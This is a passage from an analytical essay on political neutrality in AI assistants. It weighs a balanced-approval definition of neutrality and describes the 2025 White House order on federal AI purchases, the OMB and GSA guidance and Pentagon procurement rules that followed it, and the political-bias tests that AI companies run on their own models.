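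Balanced answers also did worse on some issues than the averages suggest. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent when they read a balanced answer on abortion instead of one on their side. Liberals' approval fell by 14 per cent in the same comparison on cutting police budgets. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

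The false-ideal objection largely does not apply to maximum equal approval, because developers can get close to it and Stray and colleagues explain what is good about doing so. But they treat neutrality as a means to trust, which leaves open how far an assistant should go to win it.

Pursuing balanced approval could go too far if it made answers less accurate. Suppose an answer about the minimum wage can mention a well-supported finding that one side dislikes. The two sides' approval is 0.60 and 0.72 with the finding and 0.70 each without it, so the definition favours leaving it out. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading answers, which would push assistants towards the facts, but they leave this for future research. They chose to study questions about values rather than facts, though they admit that most real disputes involve both. In Phillips-Brown's terms, balanced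 approval seems a good value for supplementing an assistant's aim, as when choosing between two equally informative answers, but a poor one for overriding it.

The definition also favors groups that rate answers harshly. If conservatives came to distrust AI and rated every answer 0.10 lower, the balanced answer would score 0.58 with them and 0.69 with liberals. An answer that leaned conservative and scored 0.62 with conservatives and 0.64 with liberals would then count as more neutral. The study found no such gap on average, but a political movement could create one by teaching its supporters to distrust assistants.

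Finally, somebody has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from research on proportional representation. If an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group with at least a quarter of the population gets one. A group with only 10 per cent would not be guaranteed one. Once a group counts as a side, its approval matters as much as the majority's, which is part of their reply to the objection that formal equality favours the powerful.

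### The White House order

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order about the language models that federal agencies buy. In it he wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace, but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The models it buys must be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

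Liberal neutrality supports a rule of this kind more strongly than it supports one for private companies, because the state is speaking to its citizens when a benefits office uses an assistant to answer the public. But the order is not even-handed, since the only example it gives of the "ideological dogmas" it forbids is one the government's opponents hold: diversity, equity and inclusion (quoted as "DEI" in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Brookings also questioned what "ideological dogmas" could mean in practice.

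The ban on partisan judgements is also weaker than it sounds. It covers only what developers do intentionally, so a model that leans liberal because of its training data may comply. It exempts judgements that users can readily see, so developers can comply by being transparent instead of neutral.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, left out the reference to DEI when it told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and will lapse after two years unless OMB extends it. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for a model's hidden instructions and the results of bias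 tests. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then backed away from the language of neutrality. Its draft contract terms, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), had repeated the order's wording almost exactly. A later draft drew more than 75 comments, and the version that took effect on 19 October 2026 dropped the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend the model's use at any time.

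On 20 October, by contrast, the Pentagon's head of acquisition policy sent out templates for writing both of the order's principles into contracts, and told officials that compliance was mandatory. A company that sells the same model to the army and to a civilian agency may therefore have to meet requirements for both neutrality and accuracy in its army contract, but only for accuracy in its civilian one.

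### The companies' own tests

Agencies that ask vendors for bias tests will mostly get tests that AI companies designed, and the tests measure different things. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, and had a model grade whether Claude helped both equally well. OpenAI tests for faults such as expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and inflaming a user's views. When Meta launched Llama 4 in 2025, it reported how often the model refused to discuss disputed topics and whether the model refused one side more than the other. All three companies treat needless refusals as a fault, although Fisher and colleagues list refusal as one way to approximate neutrality.

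Stray and colleagues object that the companies consider only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, don't ask people to rate the answers, and don't rigorously define terms such as "balance" and "bias". The first objection matters even within the United States. In their data, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether people were generally liberal or conservative, so a test based only on that divide could miss a slant on either issue.

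Testing a model with pairs of requests also requires someone to decide which requests are mirror images. Requests for the best case for and against a higher minimum wage make a fair pair, but a model would be worse if it helped equally with requests for proof that the Moon landings happened and proof that they were faked. Many political requests are less clear. One user might ask for an essay on why voter fraud is a serious problem, and another for an essay on why voter suppression is. Whether the two essays should sound equally confident depends on the evidence for each, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.
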